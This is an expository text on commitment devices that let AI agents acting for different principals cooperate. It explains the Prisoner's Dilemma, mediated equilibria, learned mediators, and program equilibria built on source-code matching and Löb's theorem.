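# Mediators, smart contracts, escrow and code transparency as commitment devices for AI agents

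## Why agents that cannot bind themselves fail to cooperate

A commitment device is anything that binds an agent's later behaviour in a way others can see and rely on, such as a signed contract or a deposit that its owner forfeits by breaking a deal. Economists have studied such devices since the 1950s, mostly for people, firms and governments. They now matter for AI as well, because software agents that run on large language models have begun to negotiate and trade on behalf of people and organisations, known as their principals. In *Project Deal*, for instance, the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long classified marketplace for employees of its San Francisco office, in which AI agents represented both parties to each trade.

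Agents with different principals can each do what is best for their own side and still leave both sides worse off than necessary. Four kinds of commitment device might prevent this: a mediator to which the agents delegate, programs that read one another's code, smart contracts, and escrow with deposits. This section starts with a case in which none of them is available, to make it easier to see what each contributes.

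### A trade between two agents

Suppose two companies, A and B, rent computing time from the same data centre. A's agent holds a slot on Monday and B's agent holds a slot on Tuesday. Each company values the slot its agent starts with at 1 and the other slot at 2. At noon each agent either transfers its slot to the other or keeps it, without knowing what the other is doing, and nobody can reverse a transfer. Transferring is the cooperative move and keeping is defection.

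If both transfer, each company gets a slot worth 2. If both keep, each has a slot worth 1. If only B's agent transfers, A has both slots, worth 3 in total, and B has nothing.

| Payoffs (A, B) | B transfers | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A transfers | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which defecting is always better for each player, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes the same game as a swap of caps between two people, and shows that the dilemma arises whenever each side values the other's item more than its own, whatever the exact payoffs. So any mutually beneficial swap has this structure if nothing stops either party from taking the other's goods and keeping its own.

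If B's agent transfers, A's agent gets 2 by transferring and 3 by keeping. If B's agent keeps, A's agent gets 0 by transferring and 1 by keeping. Keeping is better by 1 in both cases, so game theorists say it strictly dominates transferring. (A move weakly dominates another if it is never worse and is better in at least one case.) A's agent does not have to predict what B's agent will do, or even know B's payoffs. The same reasoning holds for B's agent, so both keep their slots and each company gets 1.

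Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Both companies would gain, but neither agent can bring about the change alone. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. If both agents transfer their slots, either could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by keeping its slot instead. If only one transfers, that agent could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by keeping its slot. If both keep their slots, either agent would lose by changing its move alone. Recent language models mostly defect too. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used exactly these payoffs and found that they consistently defect when they play once.

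Taking turns does not help. Suppose A's agent moves first and B's agent sees the result. B's agent will keep its slot either way, because keeping gets it 3 instead of 2 if A's agent transferred, and 1 instead of 0 if A's agent kept. A's agent can work this out in advance, so it keeps its slot too. David Hume described the same problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps the other, and both lose their harvests. Much joint work is similar. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) attributes the incentive to defect to the costs of cooperating often coming early and the benefits late.

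Games with several steps need a stricter test than Nash equilibrium. Suppose B's agent, which moves second, can also ruin both slots, leaving each company with 0. Its strategy is to ruin the slots if A's agent keeps its own, and to keep both if A's agent transfers. A's agent then gets 0 whatever it does, so it gains nothing by refusing to transfer, and transferring its slot is part of a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is not credible, because if A's agent did refuse, B's agent would get 0 by ruining the slots and 1 by leaving them alone. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points that the players never reach.

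### Promises, fixed commitments and conditional ones

Letting the agents talk first does not solve the problem. B's agent could promise to transfer its slot if A's agent does the same, but at noon keeping the slot would still yield 3 and transferring it only 2, and A's agent knows this. Outside advice that both agents are free to ignore fails for the same reason. Tewolde and colleagues point out that defection stays dominant in both cases.

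A promise has to come with a penalty for breaking it, or with something that makes breaking it impossible. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) illustrates this with the "right" to be sued, which textbooks list among the privileges of corporations. A company that nobody can sue has trouble borrowing money or signing contracts, because its partners have no protection if it breaks its promises.

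Much of Schelling's essay is about commitments that do not depend on what the other side does. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price is any higher. Paying even a little over $16,000 would now cost the buyer more than $21,000, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A commitment needs to be visible and hard to undo, because the plan could fail if the seller didn't know about the bet or paid the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from it.

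An unconditional commitment of this kind works well in haggling over a price, but it doesn't help in the trade between the two companies. If A's agent visibly binds itself to transfer its slot, B's agent again chooses between 2 and 3, so it keeps its own slot and leaves A with 0. If A's agent binds itself to keep its slot, it gets the 1 that it would have got anyway. Game theorists use the term Stackelberg commitment for a binding choice that one player makes first and the others see before responding. Even a fully credible one cannot produce cooperation here, because it gives the second player no reason to cooperate.

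*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a population in which people choose between a "moral AI", which cannot defect, and an unconstrained one, and can see which kind the other side has chosen. Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit from mutual cooperation and so prefer to cooperate if they think the other side will. With the payoffs above and an extra benefit of 2, they cooperate if they think the other side is at least 50% likely to cooperate. A visible moral AI removes their doubt about what the other side will do, but it also lets selfish people see whom they can exploit. In the model, types that earn more become more common over time, so conditional cooperators become rarer and demand for moral AI eventually disappears.

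That long-run result assumes that higher earnings spread a person's type, which may or may not be true of real users of AI. The exploitation occurs even without this assumption, but it can disappear in one variant of the model, where people may refuse to deal after seeing the other side's AI. Everyone can then adopt a moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone who has not, although Ao and Wu also find equilibria of this variant in which selfish people keep their advantage.

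Refusing to deal with the uncommitted is a way of adding a condition, and conditions are what the simple commitment lacked. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, illustrate this with a divorce. Each spouse can cooperate or be aggressive, with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each may hire a lawyer to make that choice. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types, and a spouse may also do without one. With the payoffs of the slot trade, one spouse's results look like this:

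| One spouse's choice | Other hires flexible lawyer | Other hires tough lawyer | Other cooperates, no lawyer | Other is aggressive, no lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, no lawyer | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Be aggressive, no lawyer | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Hiring the flexible lawyer is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than the alternatives and is sometimes better. If both spouses do it, both get 2, even though the game is played only once. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer gains nothing, because the other spouse's lawyer responds by turning aggressive too. If the lawyers are replaced with AI agents whose types are visible, the two companies can trade their slots.

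Conditional commitments can contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. Kalai and colleagues imagine two retailers who both advertise a price of $500 and pledge to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both pledges, since each would have to be $50 below the other. If two players instead each commit to copying the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the commitments, and nothing determines which will happen. Letting each commitment device respond to the other side's device, rather than to the move it produces, avoids both problems. A flexible lawyer, for example, responds to the kind of lawyer the other side has, which is settled before anyone acts.

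Repetition and reputation can substitute for a commitment device, but both have limits. Repetition helps only if the same agents expect to meet again, because the penalty for defecting today is the loss of cooperation later. Reputation can extend that penalty to new partners, but only if they can identify the agent and find out what it did before. Agents that meet once, or that cannot tell whom they are dealing with, need another way to make a conditional promise to cooperate credible. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses two broad ways for advanced AI systems to do this, by being transparent to one another or by relying on a third party to verify what they intend. It also notes that the ability to commit would make threats more effective.

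### Four ways to make a condition credible

The devices differ in who makes the move, what the other side can see beforehand, and what a deviator stands to lose.

A mediator is a third party that plays for the agents who delegate to it, following a rule it announces before they decide. It cannot force anyone to delegate. In the slot trade, the rule could be to transfer both slots if both agents delegate and, if only one delegates, not to transfer that agent's slot. If one agent delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too, but only 1 by staying out and keeping its slot.

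Players can submit programs that read each other's code and make the moves for them. Each program has access to everything that determines the other's choice before either acts, so a player who adds a line that defects risks losing the other program's cooperation in the same round. An equilibrium among such programs is called a program equilibrium.

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. They hold funds or permissions and run as written, without further consent from the parties. Each agent can inspect the code and what it controls, and still chooses among the moves that the contract leaves open. An agent cannot make a move that the contract rules out, however much it is willing to pay. It risks whatever it placed under the contract's control.

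Under escrow, agents still choose their own actions, but money or goods depend on those choices. A third party or a program holds the assets and releases them only when stated conditions are met, and an agent that breaks the deal loses its deposit. A payment contract, in which agents agree to transfers that depend on their actions, works on the same principle. The other side can see the terms and the deposit in advance, but someone also has to establish afterwards what each agent did.

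### What punishment can sustain, and what it cannot rule out

All of these devices make defection less attractive, and a family of results in game theory called folk theorems describes how far that can go. The name comes from the original theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Roughly, the theorems show that a great many outcomes become equilibria once players can punish deviation.

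The original setting was a repeated game. Suppose the two agents in the slot trade face the same trade repeatedly, with probability *p* of another round after each one. Both cooperate until one defects, and then both defect in every later round. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 2 per round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − *p*). An agent that defects now earns 3 in this round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when *p* is one half or more.

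Kalai and colleagues proved that conditional commitments can achieve the same range of outcomes in a two-player game played only once, even when each player is free not to commit. The range includes every payoff pair that is feasible and individually rational. A pair is feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes produces it, and individually rational if each player gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimise its payoff. That minimum is 1 in the slot trade. The range therefore includes mutual cooperation, but also a coin toss between mutual cooperation and a one-sided transfer by A, which gives A an average of 1 and B an average of 2.5. A commitment device can support a fair bargain, but the theorem doesn't imply that players will reach it rather than an unequal one.

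Tewolde and colleagues have a related result for mediators, payment contracts, repetition and one form of reputation. If some outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism can sustain it in a subgame perfect equilibrium, provided, for repetition and reputation, that another round is likely enough. Universal defection also remains a subgame perfect equilibrium. An agent gains nothing by delegating to the mediator if it expects nobody else to do so, or by signing a contract that the other side will reject.

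How much this matters depends on the device. In the divorce example, both spouses hiring tough lawyers is also an equilibrium, since neither can do better by switching alone. But a spouse loses nothing by switching to a flexible lawyer, so even a small chance that the other will do the same is reason enough to switch. If agents can lose by trying to cooperate, for example because they must pay a fee or risk ending up with 0, they also need reason to expect that the others will take part.

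## Mediators that act for the agents who delegate to them

An agent that delegates to a mediator does not risk cooperating alone, because the mediator can defect on its behalf if the other side does not delegate. Monderer and Tennenholtz first presented this model at a conference and gave the full version three years later in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). Their mediator cannot fine anyone or ban a move. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, describes it as a party that can only make reliable offers.

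### The rule and the enlarged game

The mediator adds one move, "delegate", to each player's options and publishes a rule. For every group of players who might delegate, the rule specifies a move for each member or a lottery over combinations of the members' moves. All players then choose at the same time. The mediator moves for those who delegated, the others move for themselves, and everyone receives the payoffs of the original game. If each player does best by delegating when all the others delegate, the result is a mediated equilibrium.

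In the most general version, players can also send messages to the mediator. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) point out that these messages don't change what a mediator can achieve. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that a "minimal" mediator, which learns only who has delegated, can produce every mediated equilibrium.

With the rule described earlier for the slot trade (transfer both slots if both agents delegate, keep the slot of a lone delegator), the game has nine possible outcomes:

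| Payoffs (A, B) | B transfers | B keeps | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transfers | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the last two rows, A gets 3 from either delegating or keeping if B's agent transfers, and 1 from either if it keeps. If B's agent delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant. It is strictly better than transferring the slot directly, which yields 2 if B's agent transfers and 0 otherwise. The payoffs are the same as for the flexible lawyers in the divorce example, but here one third party replaces two devices that had to recognise each other.

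As with the lawyers, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but even a small chance that the other side will delegate is enough reason for an agent to delegate too.

### Acting for agents instead of advising them

Game theorists also use the word "mediator" for a third party that only gives advice. It picks a combination of moves at random, with probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player which move to make. If each player does best by following the advice if the others do too, the result is a correlated equilibrium. A traffic light is the usual example. Such advice cannot produce cooperation in the slot trade, because keeping is still the dominant move.

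In *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues compare mediators with advisers, which they call "correlators", in games where players choose a machine to run their job. One example has two equal jobs and two machines. On the fast machine, each job takes one hour alone and two hours if both are there. On the slow machine, a job takes slightly more than two hours even alone. Both players therefore use the fast machine whatever a correlator advises, and their delays total four hours. The best arrangement puts one job on each machine, for a total of just over three hours.

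A mediator can achieve this by tossing a coin to decide which job goes to the slow machine. If only one player delegates, the mediator puts that player's job on the fast machine. When both delegate, each expects a delay of about an hour and a half, while a player that stays out when the other delegates faces at least two hours. The coin toss works because a player that delegates and loses the toss cannot then switch to the fast machine. Every correlated equilibrium corresponds to some mediated equilibrium, but this example shows that the reverse is not true.

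### Groups that might leave together

A Nash equilibrium only has to withstand one player deviating at a time. Players who can talk to each other may also deviate as a group, and AI agents could presumably do so quickly. In a strong equilibrium, no group can deviate in a way that benefits all of its members. The slot trade has no strong equilibrium without a mediator, because both agents would gain by jointly deviating from mutual defection, and in every other outcome at least one agent would gain by deviating alone.

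Such equilibria are rare more generally. *Strong equilibrium in network congestion games* classifies road networks by whether they guarantee one. If roads get slower as more drivers use them, only "extension-parallel" networks guarantee a strong equilibrium. These networks consist of routes laid side by side, with single roads attached in series. An ordinary street grid is not extension-parallel.

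With the mediator, the slot trade does have a strong equilibrium. If both agents delegate, neither gains by leaving alone, and there is nothing they could do together that would give both of them more than 2. This makes it a strong mediated equilibrium. Tennenholtz summarises two general results, both for symmetric games, in which all players have the same moves and payoffs do not depend on who is who:

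- Every *balanced* symmetric game has a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. Balanced means that there is some way to divide the total that no group could improve on by itself. In a symmetric game, this roughly means that no smaller group can secure more per head than everyone together.
- If the number of players is divisible by *k*! (that is, 1 × 2 × … × *k*), there is a mediated equilibrium with the highest total payoff that no group of *k* or fewer players gains by leaving.

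The second condition always holds for *k* = 1, so in a symmetric game a mediator can always deter single players from deviating from the best outcome. It can always deter pairs as well if the number of players is even, and groups of up to three if the number is a multiple of six. For other numbers, such an equilibrium may or may not exist. Tennenholtz notes that Israel's parliament, with 120 members, meets the condition for groups of up to five.

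In voting, a mediator can deter individuals from deviating and still fail to deter groups. Peleg and Procaccia, in *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, consider five voters who choose among options a, b, c and d, where the option with the most first places wins. Two voters rank a first, and the other three rank it last but disagree about which option is best. If everyone votes honestly, a wins with two votes. The mediator can deter any one voter from deviating by threatening to cast the other four votes for whatever that voter likes least. But the three who dislike a can leave the mediator together and vote for b, which then wins however the mediator casts the other two votes. As far as Peleg and Procaccia know, all common voting rules have this weakness. They construct other rules under which honest voting withstands group deviations.

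Punishment may also hurt the agents the mediator acts for. In another of their examples, three voters rank five options, and one of them can get a better result by lying about its ranking. The other two can punish the lie by electing the option that all three rank last. Voters acting for themselves might well back down. A mediator that has published its rule cannot, which makes the threat credible but also harms delegators if someone deviates by mistake.

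### Routing and scheduling

Research on job scheduling shows more exactly how much a mediator can help. When all jobs have the same size, the game is symmetric and a mediator can achieve the lowest possible total delay, whatever the machines are like. Davis and colleagues give an extreme example with *n* jobs and two machines. The first machine always takes slightly more than an hour, while the second takes an hour if all *n* jobs are on it and no time otherwise. Every player prefers the second machine, so the delays add up to *n* hours. A mediator that sends one randomly chosen job to the first machine cuts the total to just over one hour.

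Jobs of different sizes are harder for the mediator to schedule because they aren't interchangeable. Suppose there are two jobs, of size 1 and about 2.41. The delay in hours on the fast machine equals the total size of the jobs on it, and the slow machine is 3.83 times slower. If we weight each job's delay by its size, as Davis and colleagues do, the best arrangement puts the small job on the slow machine, for a total weighted delay of 9.66. But the small job then takes 3.83 hours, and its owner can get it done in 3.41 hours by bypassing the mediator and sharing the fast machine. The mediator could compensate that owner by sometimes giving the small job the fast machine to itself. The large job would then spend more than nine hours on the slow machine, and the added weighted delay would exactly cancel what the best arrangement saves. The two jobs therefore end up sharing the fast machine,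 for a total weighted delay of 11.66.

That is about 1.21 times the optimum, which Davis and colleagues proved is the worst case for two jobs and two machines if delay is proportional to load. For more than two jobs, they proved only that the worst case is at most 2.618 times the optimum. If delay can depend on load in any way, the best mediator does no better than the best Nash equilibrium in some games. If the aim is instead to minimise the longest delay, some Nash equilibrium already achieves the optimum, so a mediator cannot improve on the best equilibrium.

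In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz give the mediator more information. A router in a communication network can observe all the traffic that passes through it, including traffic from users who have not delegated, so its rule can depend on what those users do. They showed that such a mediator can achieve fair and efficient outcomes that are stable against deviations by groups in a very wide class of games, including scheduling jobs of different sizes. "Fair" here means making the worst-off player as well off as possible, so the result is consistent with the previous example, where the fair outcome is for both jobs to share the fast machine.

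How much information a mediator needs depends on how much stability the agents want. In the slot trade, it only needs a record of who delegated. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, set a stricter standard, under which no group can gain by deviating, *whatever the remaining players do*. The slot-trade mediator meets this standard, but they argue that the Prisoner's Dilemma is, in a sense, the only game where a mediator can do so with so little information. A mediator that sees everyone's moves can also meet it in games where a facility becomes more valuable as more players use it, but not, in general, in job scheduling, where extra users slow each other down.

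Mediators can do more if they can also promise payments. In an example from Tennenholtz, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast one to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself. If they choose the same provider, each gets 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. To keep them apart, a mediator can promise agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 the same if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 then does best by choosing the fast provider whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 does best by choosing the slow one whatever agent 1 does, so the mediator pays nothing. A mediator that can only promise payments can produce an outcome for free only if it is already a Nash equilibrium, so it could not produce the slot trade this way. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz showed that a mediator that sees all moves and can also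 promise payments meets their stricter standard for the fair outcome of scheduling games without paying anything.

Agents can also inform the mediator in other ways. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), each agent submits the move it would make itself and says whether the mediator may replace it. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) shows that when players' preferences are private and the game is large, a mediator that players are free to ignore can lead them to an outcome that would be an equilibrium if everyone's preferences were public. Such a mediator wouldn't help in the slot trade, where preferences are already known and the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

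### Mediators that learn their rule

In all of these examples, someone who knows the payoffs works out the rule by hand. This isn't practical in long interactions where nobody knows the best course of action in advance. Ivanov and colleagues therefore trained the mediator and the agents together by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Each agent was rewarded only for its own payoff and could delegate as one of its moves. The mediator's reward was the total payoff of the agents that delegated.

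This was sufficient in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a mediator, the agents learned to cooperate less than 1% of the time. When a mediator was available, they delegated to it about 96% of the time, and it learned to cooperate when both agents had delegated and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegated alone.

With three agents, a mediator that maximises its delegators' payoffs can give one agent a reason not to delegate. Suppose each agent has one unit that it can keep or put into a pool, and the pool is doubled and divided equally among all three. Compared with everyone keeping their unit, each agent gains 1 if all three contribute. If only two contribute, they gain 1/3 each and the third gains 4/3. The mediator will contribute on behalf of any two delegators, since this makes them better off. If the other two delegate, the third agent therefore does better by staying out,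 because it gains 4/3 instead of 1.

Ivanov and colleagues dealt with this by adding two constraints to the mediator's training:

- **Incentive compatibility.** An agent that delegates should expect at least as much as it would get by staying out.
- **Encouragement.** An agent that stays out should expect no more than it would get by delegating.

During training, each constraint has a weight that rises while the mediator is violating it. These weights make the mediator's objective put more value on the payoffs of delegators who might leave and subtract the payoffs of outsiders. In the three-agent game, the ideal rule is to contribute with probability 0.75 when two agents have delegated. The outsider's expected gain is then 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, the same as it would get by joining. The trained mediator contributed with probability 0.77. The table shows average rewards on a scale from 0 (nobody contributes)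 to 1 (everyone does).

| Average reward | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mediator without constraints | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mediator with constraints | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

A simpler rule would have the mediator contribute only if every agent delegates. This also makes delegating an equilibrium, but a single agent that stays out, perhaps because of a bug, would end all cooperation, whereas the learned rule preserves three quarters of it.

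Delegating for longer periods also helps. In a version of the game with ten turns and three agents, the constrained mediator achieved a reward of 0.48 when agents could leave at every turn, and 0.99 when they had to decide once for the whole game. Another experiment, with two agents and two rounds, shows why. Cooperation lowers the first agent's reward by 1 in the first round but raises it by 2 in the second. This agent delegated in the first round only about 1% of the time when it could decide each round separately, but 99% of the time when it had to decide for both rounds at once. The drawback of longer delegation is that neither the agent nor its principal can reverse the decision before the period ends.

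These are small games with known solutions, and Ivanov and colleagues did not compare their method with others. Their mediator also had access to every agent's observations and rewards during training. Companies whose agents negotiate with each other would probably be reluctant to share this information, and might have reason to misstate it.

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025) object to relying on an altruistic third party, which they argue may not work when the agents' interests conflict sharply with the common good. In their alternative, each agent proposes a move, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all the agents commit, they must carry out their proposals. If even one refuses, they are all free to act as they like. In several social dilemmas, agents trained this way earned more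 than agents with a learned mediator. This approach removes the risk that a mediator's goals will differ from the agents' goals, but something must still hold the agents to the plan. In these experiments, the simulated environment did so.

### Who writes the rule, and who gains from it

A mediator that increases the total payoff may still divide it very unevenly. Ivanov and colleagues tested a game with the payoffs of the slot trade and one extra move, a "sacrifice" by the second agent that gives the first agent 5 and the second 0. A mediator without constraints chose the sacrifice because its total of 5 is higher than the 4 from mutual cooperation. In response, the second agent almost never delegated. With the constraints, the mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%, and both agents nearly always delegated.

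Ivanov and colleagues call their mediator fair in the sense that no delegator does worse than it would by itself. The mediator meets that standard, and its total payoff of about 4.35 was close to the achievable maximum of 4.5. But on average the first agent gets about 3.2 from this mixture and the second about 1.2, compared with 1 each under mutual defection. At the theoretical maximum, the second agent would gain nothing over mutual defection. A mediator instructed to choose mutual cooperation would have given each agent 2, with a slightly lower total payoff.

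Payments between the agents could let them maximize the total payoff and decide separately how to divide it. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) proposes a mediator that makes each player a binding offer of a recommended strategy and a schedule of payments. Some players' payments fund the subsidies to others, so no outside money is needed. In the sacrifice game, the first agent could pay the second to give up its payoff. Players need more information under such a scheme, because to decide whether to accept, each must know the others' payoffs well enough to predict what they would do if it withdrew.

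Voluntary delegation only slightly limits what a biased mediator can do. In the slot trade, an agent that stays out can expect a payoff of 1. A mediator that favours company B could announce that if both agents delegate, it will transfer both slots 60% of the time and only A's slot the other 40%. A's agent would get an average of 1.2 and B's agent 2.4, and delegating would still be weakly dominant for both. The mediator could instead charge each side a fee of 0.9 for a successful trade and keep most of the gains.

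A mediator can even leave agents worse off than they would be without it. In the earlier example of the two service providers, one agent would normally get 6 and the other 4. Suppose a mediator offers to toss a coin for the fast provider, and charges each agent 1.3 if both delegate. Each then expects 5 − 1.3 = 3.7, which is less than even the worse-off agent would normally get. If only one agent delegates, the mediator sends it to the fast provider 80% of the time and to the slow one otherwise, which leaves the other agent with an average of 3.6 whichever provider it chooses. Once both are delegating, neither can gain by leaving alone, so they would have to leave together. A strong mediated equilibrium rules out this exploitation because it must be stable against groups as well as individuals. Stability against groups therefore protects agents from the mediator as well as from each other,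 but it is only useful to agents that can coordinate their exit.

One response is to let the agents write the rule themselves. Tewolde and colleagues, for instance, had language models propose mediators and vote on them. But a rule that suits everyone who delegates may still harm outsiders, as when competing sellers use a mediator to run a cartel. The value of any published rule also depends on the assurance that the mediator will follow it, which is why Monderer and Tennenholtz already asked whether cryptography could replace a trusted party.

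## Programs that read each other's source code

Agents can also make their cooperation conditional without a third party if each is a program whose code the other can read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, formalised this as a program game, in which each player submits a program. Every program receives the text of all the submitted programs and outputs a move or a lottery over moves. The players then receive the payoffs of the original game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

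In the slot trade, companies A and B would each submit a program that decides whether to transfer the company's slot. Because programs are also files, each can read the other and base its move on what it finds. If the programs ignore each other, keeping the slot is still the dominant move. Unlike a mediator, the computer that runs the programs has no rule of its own.

### Copy-matching

The simplest program that sustains cooperation compares the two texts. If the other program is identical to it, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects.

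If both companies submit this program, each gets 2. If A submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so B's program keeps its slot and A gets at most 1. The same is true for B, so the two programs form a program equilibrium. The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces it to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

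The program has to refer to its own text. The programming language can make that text available, as Tennenholtz's does, or the programmer can write a "quine", a program that reproduces its own source code.

A more serious problem is that the programs must match exactly. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of a changed comment. Comments are notes for human readers and don't affect what a program does, but if company B adds one to its copy, the texts differ, both programs defect, and each company gets 1 instead of 2. Oesterheld gives similar examples in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. An extra space ends cooperation, and so does writing the same rule in a different order, as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate".

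Companies that can talk beforehand can agree on a text. The program then works much like a contract that takes effect only if both sides sign the same version. Agreeing on a text is much harder for companies that write their programs separately, perhaps years apart and for more complicated tasks than swapping slots. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) considers giving each program a list of acceptable texts. But someone would have to vet every text in advance, and a program would still defect against a perfectly cooperative program that wasn't on its list.

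Comparing what programs do would be better than comparing how they are written, but it is far harder. In a paper also called *Program Equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge let each player state conditions on the others' behaviour, such as "cooperate if the other cooperates", and look for outcomes that satisfy everyone's conditions. Players can then cooperate even if their programs are written differently. But checking whether such an outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. There may also be several such outcomes or none, as with the players in the first section who each committed to copying the other's move.

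### Which outcomes matching programs can sustain

Copy-matching is brittle, but it can support many outcomes when the programs' texts match. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for games with any number of players. A program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that give each player at least the minimum it could secure against the others, as long as the players can produce those payoffs by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random.

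To achieve this, all players submit the same program text. It lists each player's part in the agreed outcome and, for each player, the moves the others would use to hold that player to its minimum payoff. Each program checks whether the other programs match its own text. If they all do, it plays its part. If one player submits a different text, the remaining programs punish that player with the listed moves. The theorem assumes that only one player deviates at a time and that every program eventually stops and produces a move. Tennenholtz guarantees that programs stop by using a language without loops.

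Restricting players to separate lotteries can lower both players' payoffs. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. With separate lotteries, the most both players can get is 3.125 each on average, by each fighting with probability 5/8. Tossing a single coin to decide who gives way would give each of them 5 on average.

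Their commitment folk theorem also covers such joint lotteries, which the players can run without an outsider. Each player submits a description of the lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to pick the outcome. As long as one player chooses its number at random, the fractional part is random whatever the other player chooses, so neither can bias the result. If the descriptions differ, both devices play their fallback moves, which the players choose to hold each other to the minimum.

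This works only if neither player sees the other's number before choosing its own. The proof is for two players, but Kalai and colleagues explain that it extends to more if the punishing players can coordinate their moves. The players must also name exactly the same lottery, just as Tennenholtz's players must submit exactly the same text.

In the slot trade, separate lotteries can produce every pair of average payoffs that a joint lottery could, because transferring a slot lowers its owner's payoff by 1 and raises the other company's by 2, whatever the other company does.

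### Programs that look for a proof

Instead of comparing texts, a program can run the other program and see what it does. But if both programs do this, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on forever. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem with a program called FairBot, which tries to prove that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about what programs do.

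FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because there is a short proof that the program will cooperate. It defects against a program that always defects, because there is no proof that the program will cooperate (assuming that the axioms don't prove falsehoods).

The outcome is much less obvious when two FairBots play each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen. After a few minutes of discussion, around 95% guessed that both programs would fail to find a proof and would therefore defect. This guess is natural because a proof that A's program cooperates seems to require a proof that B's program does, which seems to require another proof about A's program, and so on.

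In fact, both programs cooperate. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let C be the statement "both programs cooperate". The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a proof of C. Each FairBot will then find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate, and C is true.
2. Step 1 relies only on the code of the two programs, so the axioms are enough to prove it. In other words, there is a proof of "if C is provable, then C is true".
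3. Löb's theorem states that if there is a proof of "if X is provable, then X is true", there is also a proof of X itself.
4. There is therefore a proof of C. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Step 3 is the surprising part. The usual proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians construct with a standard technique. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then C is true".

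1. Suppose S is provable. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so it is then also provable *that S is provable*. Combining this with S itself gives a proof of C. So if S is provable, C is provable too.
2. The programs' code ensures that if C is provable, C is true.
3. Putting these together, if S is provable, then C is true. But this is exactly what S states, so we have just proved S.
4. Since S is provable, and S states that C is true in that case, C is true. These four steps are themselves a proof of C.

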